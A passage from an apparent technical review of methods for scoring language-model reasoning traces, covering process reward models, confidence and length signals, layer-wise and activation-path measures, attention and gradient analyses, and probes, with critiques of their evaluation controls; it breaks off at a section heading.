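In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team (not the group behind GPRM) compared labels from rollouts, an LLM judge and people. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
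|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The order of the first three rows reverses for best-of-8 selection, as one would expect if rollout labels train a PRM to predict correct answers. But that reversal depends on a one-point difference, much smaller than the differences on ProcessBench, and none of the four PRMs did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

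Only the first two rows use the same solutions, so only the difference between them isolates the effect of the labels. PRM800K contains different solutions, and part of its advantage could come from them. Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their rollout labels was better at selecting answers to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different model than the ones they were grading. Their result doesn't conflict with Qwen's ProcessBench scores, because judging utility helps a PRM select answers.

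The results by difficulty fit the two kinds of labelling mistake. On grade-school problems, where rollouts usually succeed after a correct step, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH's olympiad problems, they scored 19.8 and 44.3 respectively. The rollout-trained PRM accepted 54.4% of the correct solutions to these problems, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86.3%.

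Omni-MATH also has 259 solutions that, like the $18 variant, reach a correct answer after a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels. This is the clearest evidence that rollout labels are a poor substitute for judgements of logical validity.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen then combined rollouts with a judge and kept only solutions where both methods located the first error in the same place. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it detected errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter would discard the $18 variant, because the rollouts show no error and a good judge would flag S2. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team trained on a larger dataset filtered this way found the error in 56.0% of those 259 Omni-MATH solutions.

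They also found that PRMs trained on rollout labels need a different way of scoring whole solutions. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct. With rollout labels, each score instead estimates how the whole solution will end, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. For these PRMs, the score of the last step alone worked best in best-of-8 selection. That score is close to a prediction of whether the final answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that rollout labels remain tied to the final answer.

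## Signals from token probabilities and layer-by-layer predictions

Resampling one long trace can take tens of millions of tokens. Internal signals need far less computation because they reuse numbers the model already computes while writing the trace. Researchers usually validate these signals by testing whether they predict a correct final answer.

### Length, entropy and confidence

The length of a trace costs nothing to measure. Token probabilities are nearly free too, provided the software saves them during generation. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token j has probability pⱼ, then:

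- H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose a model working on the pens problem has just written "4 × $4 = $" and gives "16" a probability of 0.9 and "18" a probability of 0.1. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. It would be 0.69 if the two tokens were equally likely and 0 if the model were certain of one of them.

Confidence has several definitions. The simplest one that Lee and Hockenmaier list is the probability of the most likely token, here 0.9. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) average over the k most likely tokens instead:

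- C = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

C is higher when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other tokens on the list then have very little, and their large negative logarithms raise C. With k = 2, C is 1.20 for the 0.9 and 0.1 split and 0.69 for an even split.

H and this C do not depend on which token the software picks, so at this point in the pens trace they are the same whether the model writes "16" or "18". The false step in the $18 variant could therefore affect them only at later tokens. The log-probability of the chosen token, however, is −0.11 for "16" and −2.30 for "18".

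### Filtering traces by confidence

Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, uses confidence to improve majority voting, where a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. It averages C over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole trace can hide a stretch of low confidence. A trace's score is the average for its lowest-confidence window, the lowest-confidence 10% of its windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of traces and weights each one's vote by its score.

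The table gives accuracy with 512 traces per question, using the score for the last 2,048 tokens. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Model and question set | One trace | Majority vote | Top 10% by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
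| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem. The gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT is much larger. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence. If a model is most confident in its wrong traces, the filter discards the votes that could have corrected the answer.

DeepConf can also stop traces early. It finishes 16 traces, sets a threshold from their scores, and abandons any later trace whose windowed confidence falls below it. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 traces, and accuracy was 97.9% instead of 97.1%. Part of that reduction comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. This rule could also work with a plain majority vote.

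The gains may depend on how many traces are available. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), scores of this kind barely changed the vote among 128 traces per question, except when the filter kept only 10% of them. That left about 13 traces in the vote, compared with 51 in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

### Confidence or length

Researchers often measure how well a score separates correct traces from incorrect ones by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct traces score 5 and 3, and two incorrect ones score 4 and 1. The correct trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5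 on average, and a value below 0.5 means incorrect traces tend to score higher.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) audited DeepConf's least-confident-window score on 500 mathematics problems, using 16 traces per problem from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The AUROC compares only traces of the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf, least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
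| Length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicted, the remainder was no better than chance. Length affects the score partly because a long, slowly drifting series tends to have a lower minimum than a short one. Within single MATH500 traces, the lowest windowed confidence fell by 0.74 as the measured stretch grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 after Mallappa shuffled the confidence values, which removes slow drifts.

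Controlling for length may also remove some real information. A confused model might hesitate more and therefore write more, so confusion would cause both the low confidence and the length. The audit therefore shows only that confidence adds nothing to length on these traces, and confidence may still be related to how well the model reasons. Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and incorrect traces to compare, and DeepConf's reported gains come from larger models and harder problems.

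Mallappa also simulated early stopping. On MATH500, using half the compute of a full vote, simply sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule based on confidence. On GSM8K, the two approaches had nearly the same accuracy.

Low confidence is not a reliable sign of a bad step either. Fu and colleagues say that repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at such words, but by a similar amount in correct and incorrect traces, and that incorrect traces contained only slightly more of them. If a model writes "4 × $4 = $18" and then "No, that is $16", its confidence may well be lowest at the correction, even though that is the most useful step in the trace.

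### Conditional V-information

Confidence measures how sure a model is of its next token, which may have little to do with the answer. Conditional V-information measures how much a step helps a model predict the answer. In classical information theory, S2 would add no information, because the pens question already determines the answer, $4. V-information includes only information that a given class of models, V, can use, so a worked-out total can add a lot of it for a limited model.

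Lee and Hockenmaier give the formula for a question q, a piece of text t and an answer a:

- CVI(t → a | q) = ln g(a | q, t) − ln g′(a | q)

Here g is a model trained to predict the answer with the text, and g′ is one trained to predict it without the text. If S2 raises the probability of $4 from 0.5 to 0.9, its score is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. S3, which counts the pens again, would score about 0 if it left the probability unchanged.

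The method needs training data and two trained predictors, each of which must run once for every step it scores. *ReCEval* (2023) also conditions on the earlier steps and rates a trace by its least informative step. It doesn't need an answer key because it measures information about the answer the trace predicts, but this also means a false step can score well. For example, in a trace that ends in $2, "4 × $4 = $18" makes the final answer much easier to predict. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) instead trains one supervisor model and compares the log-probability it gives the correct answer before and after each step.

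*Think or Not?* (2025) describes a version that needs no training. Before the first step and after each step, the researchers add a prompt for the final answer and read the model's probabilities for the candidate answers. A step's information gain is how much it reduces the entropy over those answers. A four-step trace needs five short runs. This method resembles the forced answering of Bogdan and colleagues, but it reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling 100 completions. It probably undervalues plans too.

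Entropy can fall without progress, because the model may be growing more confident in a wrong answer. *Think or Not?* therefore also tracks the gain towards the correct answer, which is closer to utility. When a is the correct answer, conditional V-information also measures utility, but only for the trained predictors. S2 may help them even if the model that wrote S2 didn't use it.

### The deep-thinking ratio

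In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), from the University of Virginia and Google, look at how a prediction develops inside the model. Normally, only the last layer's activations become token probabilities. The same calculation also works on earlier layers, and gives a rough prediction at each one. Their algorithm does the following for every token the model writes:

1. It computes a next-token prediction from each layer.
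2. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's.
3. It finds the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and treats the prediction as settled there.
4. It counts the token as a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the stack.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the trace. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles at layer 31 or later. For example, if "16" in S2 settles at layer 33 and "packs" at layer 12, only "16" counts. A trace of 20 tokens with three deep-thinking tokens has a ratio of 0.15. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, function words such as "and" often settled early, while tokens that followed "=" settled late.

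Chen and colleagues interpret late settling as effort. They tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with 25 traces per question. They ranked the traces by each measure, divided them into five groups and correlated the measure with accuracy across the groups.

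| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (distance from an even spread over all tokens) | 0.605 |
| Shorter length | 0.594 |
| Lower entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 |

The paper also reports a more striking pair of correlations, 0.828 for the ratio and −0.544 for length, but only for GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level. Across all 32 combinations of model and question set, the ratio's advantage is much smaller. The ratio had a positive correlation in 30 combinations and shorter length in 29, and shorter length had the higher correlation in 12.

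A correlation over five group averages can also look much stronger than the relationship across individual traces. If accuracy rose evenly from 58% in the lowest group to 62% in the highest, the correlation could be 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.52.

The results depend heavily on how the algorithm measures distance between predictions. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen-Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL divergence, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to KL's numerical instability. They also found that higher reasoning levels of GPT-OSS-120B gave better accuracy but lower ratios, possibly because the computation was spread over more tokens, so they caution against comparing ratios between models or reasoning levels. This finding is also a reason to doubt that the ratio measures effort independently of length.

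### Half the compute

Chen and colleagues use the ratio to choose which traces to finish, in a method called Think@n. It starts 48 traces and computes each one's ratio from the first 50 tokens. It then completes the 24 with the highest ratios and takes a vote over their answers.

| Question set | GPT-OSS-120B, full vote | GPT-OSS-120B, Think@n | Qwen3-4B, full vote | Qwen3-4B, Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
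| AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

These results support the claim of equal or better accuracy with about half as many generated tokens. Reading every layer's prediction for 50 tokens adds little computation when traces run to thousands of tokens. But any rule that drops half the traces this early would save about as many tokens. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 randomly chosen traces, so it is unclear how much the ratio contributes to accuracy. Mallappa's early-stopping results suggest that such a vote could be hard to beat. Selecting traces by self-certainty, with the same number of generated tokens, was less accurate than Think@n in seven of the eight comparisons, which is some evidence that the ratio helps.

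The gains are also small compared with the noise. In a separate test of how many opening tokens to use, the full vote on AIME 2025 scored 90.0% rather than 92.7%, with the same number of tokens. That 2.7-point difference is larger than the gain from Think@n. In the same test, using the first 50 tokens worked about as well as using the whole trace. A model has usually done little more than restate the problem in its first 50 tokens, so the selection may depend more on how a trace begins than on the effort behind its reasoning.

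Nobody else seems to have published a replication of the correlations. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter version of the algorithm and reports that it flags too many tokens to be informative by itself. That version counts a prediction as settled only if it stays close to the final one in every later layer. Chen and colleagues' rule requires the prediction to come close only once, so their rule should flag fewer tokens, and the criticism may not fully apply.

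### The path of the activations

In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) follow the activations from the beginning of a trace to the end. They divide the trace into blocks of 500 tokens and average each layer's activations within a block. Each block becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the trace becomes a path through it. For a layer's block averages h₁ to h_N, let the drift be u = h_N − h₁ and the update at block n be vₙ = hₙ − hₙ₋₁. They compute three scores for each layer and average them over layers:

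- Net change = |u| / N
- Cumulative change = Σₙ |vₙ|
- Aligned change = the average cosine similarity between vₙ and u

Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose a path goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). The drift has length 5, so net change is 5/3, or 1.67. Cumulative change is 3 + 4 = 7. The two updates have similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with the drift, so aligned change is 0.7. A straight path to the same point would have a cumulative change of 5 and an aligned change of 1.

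The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and 180 travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of points. Each model wrote five traces per problem. Correct traces tended to have larger net and aligned change and smaller cumulative change. The average AUROCs were 0.71 for net, 0.74 for cumulative and 0.73 for aligned change. The highest AUROC was 0.947, for cumulative change with Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, but Qwen3-14B's highest on GPQA was 0.671.

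Entropy's average AUROC was only 0.44, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Vilas and colleagues measured entropy only at the token where the model begins its final answer. They also reversed the sign of cumulative change because lower values are better, but apparently didn't do so for entropy, where lower values should also be better. Reversing entropy's sign raises its average AUROC to only 0.56, but for Phi-4 on GPQA it raises the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.77, above all three path scores. The detailed results may also contain a copying error, because Phi-4's correlations on the route problems match DeepSeek's on AIME almost digit for digit.

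All three path scores depend on length. Cumulative change adds a term for every block, while net change divides by the number of blocks. For aligned change, if n updates of equal size point in unrelated directions, each has a similarity of about 1/√n with the drift, which is 0.32 for 10 updates and 0.16 for 40. Short traces would therefore score better on all three even if the activations changed at random. Vilas and colleagues don't report an AUROC for length, but picking the shortest of the five traces gave 1.4 points lower accuracy on average than a majority vote, so length alone is a poor way to choose an answer in their data.

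Their early-selection test is better controlled because it compares traces of the same length that answer the same question. After 2,000 tokens of each of the five traces, a small trained classifier used the path scores to choose one to finish. The chosen trace was more accurate than a majority vote in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and the method used 49% to 72% fewer tokens. The gains on AIME were one or two problems out of 30.

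### Correct answers as a stand-in for good traces

Fu, Chen, Vilas and their colleagues all describe their signals as measures of reasoning quality, but they test them against whether the final answer is correct. This is harmless if the aim is to choose the right answer. Treating the results as evidence about logical validity requires assuming that traces with correct answers are usually valid and traces with wrong answers are usually invalid.

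The assumption is fairly safe for easy problems but unreliable for hard ones. In ProcessBench, about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers are faulty, so a signal that perfectly predicted whether answers were correct would give its highest scores to many faulty solutions. It would also give a high score to the $18 variant and a low score to a long, valid argument that ends with a copying mistake.

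The assumption also does not concern faithfulness. A model that recalls the answer to the pens problem could be very confident throughout its trace, and DeepConf would then rank that trace highly. Researchers need to compare a signal with step labels or causal tests to find out whether it measures logical validity or faithfulness.

### Easy questions and good traces

A signal can also predict correct answers without distinguishing good traces from bad ones. Suppose a model writes ten traces for the pens problem, nine of them correct, and ten for an olympiad problem, one of them correct. A signal gives every pens trace 0.9 and every olympiad trace 0.2. There are 100 ways to pair a correct trace with an incorrect one:

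- In 81 pairs, the correct trace is about pens and the incorrect one is from the olympiad problem, so the correct one scores higher.
- In 1 pair, it is the other way round, and the correct one scores lower.
- In 18 pairs, both traces answer the same question, so they tie.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the signal only reflects which question is easy. Comparing traces of the same question holds difficulty constant, and the AUROC within each question in this example is 0.5.

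*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that certainty scores separated correct from incorrect traces less well within a question than across questions, in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. For the logit gap, one of these scores, the correct trace scored higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, counting ties as half. The AUROC over all pairs was 0.799, close to the different-question figure because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

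The main studies applied this control unevenly:

| Study | Same-question comparison | Control for length |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | When filtering votes | Not in the main results |
| Chen and colleagues | In Think@n, but not in the correlations | Equal-length openings in Think@n |
| Vilas and colleagues | In early selection, but not in the AUROCs | Equal-length openings in early selection |
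| Mallappa | Throughout | Yes |

Question difficulty may therefore explain part of the 0.687 correlation for the deep-thinking ratio and the AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for the path scores. It can't explain the gains from choosing among traces for the same question, although those gains are smaller and less consistent.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a stricter, preregistered test. Summaries of a model's internal dynamics early in a trace added no detectable AUROC to a prediction based on difficulty alone. A later search over openings of 128 to 2,048 tokens found no length at which they helped. The researchers also closely reconstructed an earlier study's positive result, which fell to chance when they compared traces of the same problem. These results are hard to reconcile with Vilas and colleagues' early selection at 2,000 tokens, though the two studies summarise the activations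 differently. Signals that appear later in a trace could still be informative.

Even comparing answers to the same question can leave other confounders. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 237 pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. In 78% of the pairs, the incorrect answer came earlier in its text. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, so it mostly tracked which answer came earlier in its text. A signal that favours late answers could do worse than chance on Mallappa's traces, where shorter traces were more often correct.

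## Signals from attention, gradients and trained probes

The signals in the previous section mostly score whole traces, and researchers usually check them against correct answers. Attention, gradients and probes can score single steps, and several studies compare those scores with causal tests. These three methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on open-weight models.

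### Receiver heads

Each layer divides its attention among several units called heads, and each head has its own weights for the earlier tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences:

1. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, they averaged the attention it received from later sentences at least four places away.
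3. They calculated the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest.

Heads with high kurtosis are called receiver heads. If a long version of the pens trace opened with a plan, a receiver head might give that plan ten times as much attention as it gives any other sentence.

Some heads do this consistently. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Disabling receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than disabling random ones, which suggests that they help the model reach correct answers.

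Receiver heads gave the most attention to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. This roughly matches the resampling results for kinds of sentence, but the match is weak for individual sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger resampling effects on later sentences, but the average Spearman rank correlation was only 0.22. That comparison doesn't cover effects on the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets.

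In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to legal reasoning. They also found influential sentences, but these centred on facts. A head that attends more to plans in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to which sentences matter in other subjects.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

A sentence can receive attention without affecting what follows. To measure its effect, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to it, in every layer and head, and reran the model on the same trace. They then calculated the KL divergence between the original and new predictions for each later token, and averaged the logarithms over each later sentence.

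If we block S2 in the pens trace, the "16" in S4 should become harder to predict, unless the model works out the total again. Predictions for the tokens in S3, which counts pens, should change little. The method maps direct links between sentences, without the indirect effects that resampling includes.

In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the map linked the sentence where the model decided to recheck its first answer (20 bits) to a much later one where it noted that the two answers disagreed. It also linked the number's decimal value to the later sentences where the model verified it. An intervention supports these links, which a person could also have guessed by reading the trace.

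The map correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, but the average Spearman correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, where direct effects probably make up more of the total. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such low figures. Even if half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, removing it would raise 0.20 only to about 0.28 (0.20/√0.5).

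Blocking attention to a sentence takes far less computation than resampling because the model only processes the text that follows it again. For a trace of 144 sentences, blocking each sentence in turn means processing about 72 times the length of the trace, compared with up to 7,200 times for resampling with 100 rollouts per sentence. However, the model was not trained on text with blocked sentences, so some of the measured effect may come from the disruption itself rather than the loss of the sentence's content. The later text also stays the same, so if the blocked sentence contains a total that the trace repeats elsewhere, the model can still use it.

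### Attention from the final solution

Reasoning models usually write a long trace and then a short solution for the user. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that put more weight on the essential steps of the trace while the model writes that solution. A step's score is the total attention it receives from the solution's tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the step.

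To find these heads, the researchers used 300 questions that were fairly easy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Three language models labelled each step essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the steps all three agreed on. They then paired every essential step with every redundant step from the same trace and counted how often the essential step scored higher. The best head ranked 95% of pairs correctly in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Most heads were at or below the 50% expected by chance.

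These percentages measure agreement with annotation, not causal importance. Nie and colleagues came closer to measuring causal importance in a separate test. They took correct traces from the harder AIME 2024 problems, removed either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, and had the model write a final solution. Removing high-scoring steps lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, while removing low-scoring steps made little difference.

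The model's solution may attend most to a step that already states the answer, and removing that step would naturally hurt performance. Nie and colleagues don't describe excluding such steps. The test also removes many steps at once, so it supports the ranking as a whole but not the score of any single step.

### Sufficient and attainable traces

Gradients are another way to rank steps. A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed very slightly. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find the core, which is the smallest set of steps from which a model can still reach the correct answer.

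The first is sufficiency. The researchers give the model the question and the chosen steps T, add the opening words of a final answer and sample five completions:

- Sufficiency(T) = number of correct completions / 5

A single step saying "The answer is $4" would pass this test, although the model would be unlikely to write it straight after a hard question. The second condition, attainability, rules out such sets. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is high for text the model finds surprising. With every perplexity measured after the question:

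- Attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full trace))

Suppose the full pens trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer has 12, and S2 and S4 together have 4. Their attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.8. The core is the shortest set that scores at least 0.8 on both measures.

Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only correct traces for problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without a trace. This makes it more likely that the trace was needed, and would probably exclude the pens problem.

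They also deleted "shortcut" steps, those that state the answer or are enough on their own to reach it. They then kept the trace only up to the point where the model could answer. Deleting shortcuts stops the method from just selecting the conclusion, but it may also discard important steps. In the pens trace, S2 would probably count as a shortcut, because a model that has the total can easily subtract it from $20. For the smallest model on HARP, only 726 of 2,169 correct traces still supported the answer after this deletion, so the results come from fairly redundant traces.

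### Removing steps with gradients as a guide

A trace with 60 steps has over a billion billion possible subsets, so Nikankin and colleagues used a greedy search, which makes one removal at a time. They defined the influence of step i on a later step j as:

- I(i, j) = ‖∂(Σₜ pₜ) / ∂Eᵢ‖

Here pₜ is the probability of token t in step j, and Eᵢ holds the numbers that represent step i's tokens at the model's input. The double bars denote the size of the gradient. In the pens trace, I(2, 4) should be large if slightly changing the representation of S2 would make S4 noticeably more or less probable.

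The search works like this:

1. Start from the last step that the model needs before it can answer, and work backwards, adding the earlier steps with the most influence on the steps already chosen.
2. Use the smallest share of influence that keeps sufficiency and attainability at 0.8 or more.
3. Rank the chosen steps by their average influence on later steps.
4. Try to remove the least influential step, and put it back if either score falls below 0.8. Continue until no single step can go.

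For comparison, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro choose and rank the steps by reading them, and also tried removing steps in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the shortened trace, where smaller is better.

| Model | HARP, random | HARP, Gemini | HARP, gradients | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, Gemini | MATH-500, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
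| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

Gradients gave the smallest core in nine of the ten comparisons, but their lead over random removal was only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Random removal was ahead in the tenth, OLMo on HARP, but that result is uncertain because another table in the paper lists OLMo's core on HARP as 20.1% instead of 26.3%, which would put gradients ahead.

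Random removal performs almost as well because every method checks each removal by running the model. Those checks apparently account for most of the reduction, and the order in which steps are tried adds little. But random removal needs many more checks, because it skips the first stage and treats every step as a candidate. Gradients therefore save computation even where the core they produce is barely smaller than the one from random removal.

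Gemini's ranking did worse than random removal in all ten comparisons, by 5 to 12 points. So steps that look important to a reader may be a poor starting point for finding a small sufficient set.

However, a greedy search doesn't necessarily find the steps the model relied on. If two steps gave the same total, the search would delete whichever it tried first, even if the model had used that one in the original run. The search may also keep some steps only because deleting them would make the remaining text too surprising. One step labelled important in the paper's examples is "Let's compute vectors."

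Gradients can also miss important steps because they measure the effect of tiny changes. If a model is almost certain to write "16" in S4, a slight change to S2 may barely affect that probability, even though deleting S2 would change it substantially. The checks with the model reduce this risk in the search, but a gradient score used alone doesn't include them.

### Probes for important steps

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a probe could identify important steps from activations without any search. They labelled steps in the core "important" and steps that the first stage had dropped "removable". They averaged each step's activations over its tokens in every layer and trained a small neural network to predict the label from these averages. The activations contain nothing from later in the trace, so the probe makes its prediction before the model has written the steps that might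 depend on this one.

The test used equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy on HARP. The third column uses activations computed for a step without the question or earlier steps.

| Model | With context | Without context | With context, labels from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 68.9% | 82.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% | 82.1% |
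| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6% | 70.5% | 80.9% |

The last column is a control. Gradients come from the same model as the activations, so a probe trained on gradient-guided labels might have learned only to predict gradients. Labels from random removal don't depend on gradients, and on HARP the probes predicted them about as well as the original labels. On MATH-500 the probes scored 74.9% to 80.1% on the random-removal labels, slightly below the 80.5% to 83.8% for the original labels. Probes trained on meaningless labels scored about 50%. The control is good evidence that the probes learned more than gradients, although both kinds of label depend on the same rules for sufficiency and attainability.

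Three features of the test probably make the 80% figure too high. The test leaves out the steps that the second stage removed, which were probably the hardest to classify and made up about 40% of the shortened trace for GPT-OSS on HARP. The researchers reported the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training. They also appear to have divided the data by step rather than by problem, so steps from one trace could be in both the training set and the test set. The share of removable steps varies widely between traces, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the trace.

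### Reading the text and reading the activations

On a sample of the same steps, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right at most 60% of the time, even when it was given the whole trace. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to identify important steps.

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while Gemini had none. Gemini was also told to call a step essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it, which is close to coherence, but the labels recorded whether the model could still reach the answer without the step. A judge that followed Gemini's instructions perfectly would call S2 essential in the pens trace, even if the model could still answer $4 without it.

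Other evidence suggests that a step's importance is hard to judge from its text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures importance by how much the step changes the chance that rollouts match the original answer. By this measure, important steps were fairly rare, and an LLM judge failed to locate them precisely. Models fine-tuned for the task found them reasonably well in incorrect responses but poorly in correct ones.

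But a further experiment by Nikankin and colleagues is evidence against their conclusion. They gave one model's traces to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict the first model's labels. This probe was about as accurate as one trained on the first model's activations, even though the second model had only the question and the text. The text must therefore contain enough information for this accuracy, so the original probe's advantage over a prompted judge doesn't come from private information about how the first model worked. It seems to come from training a classifier on rich representations of the text.

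Suppose the computing model and the recalling model both write the pens trace, and a third model reads it. A probe on the third model must give S2 the same score in both cases, because the text is identical. If such a probe does as well as one on the writer's own activations, the labels may mostly describe what any competent reader needs from a trace, and much less what the model that wrote it relied on, which is what matters for faithfulness.

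### Probes that predict resampling scores

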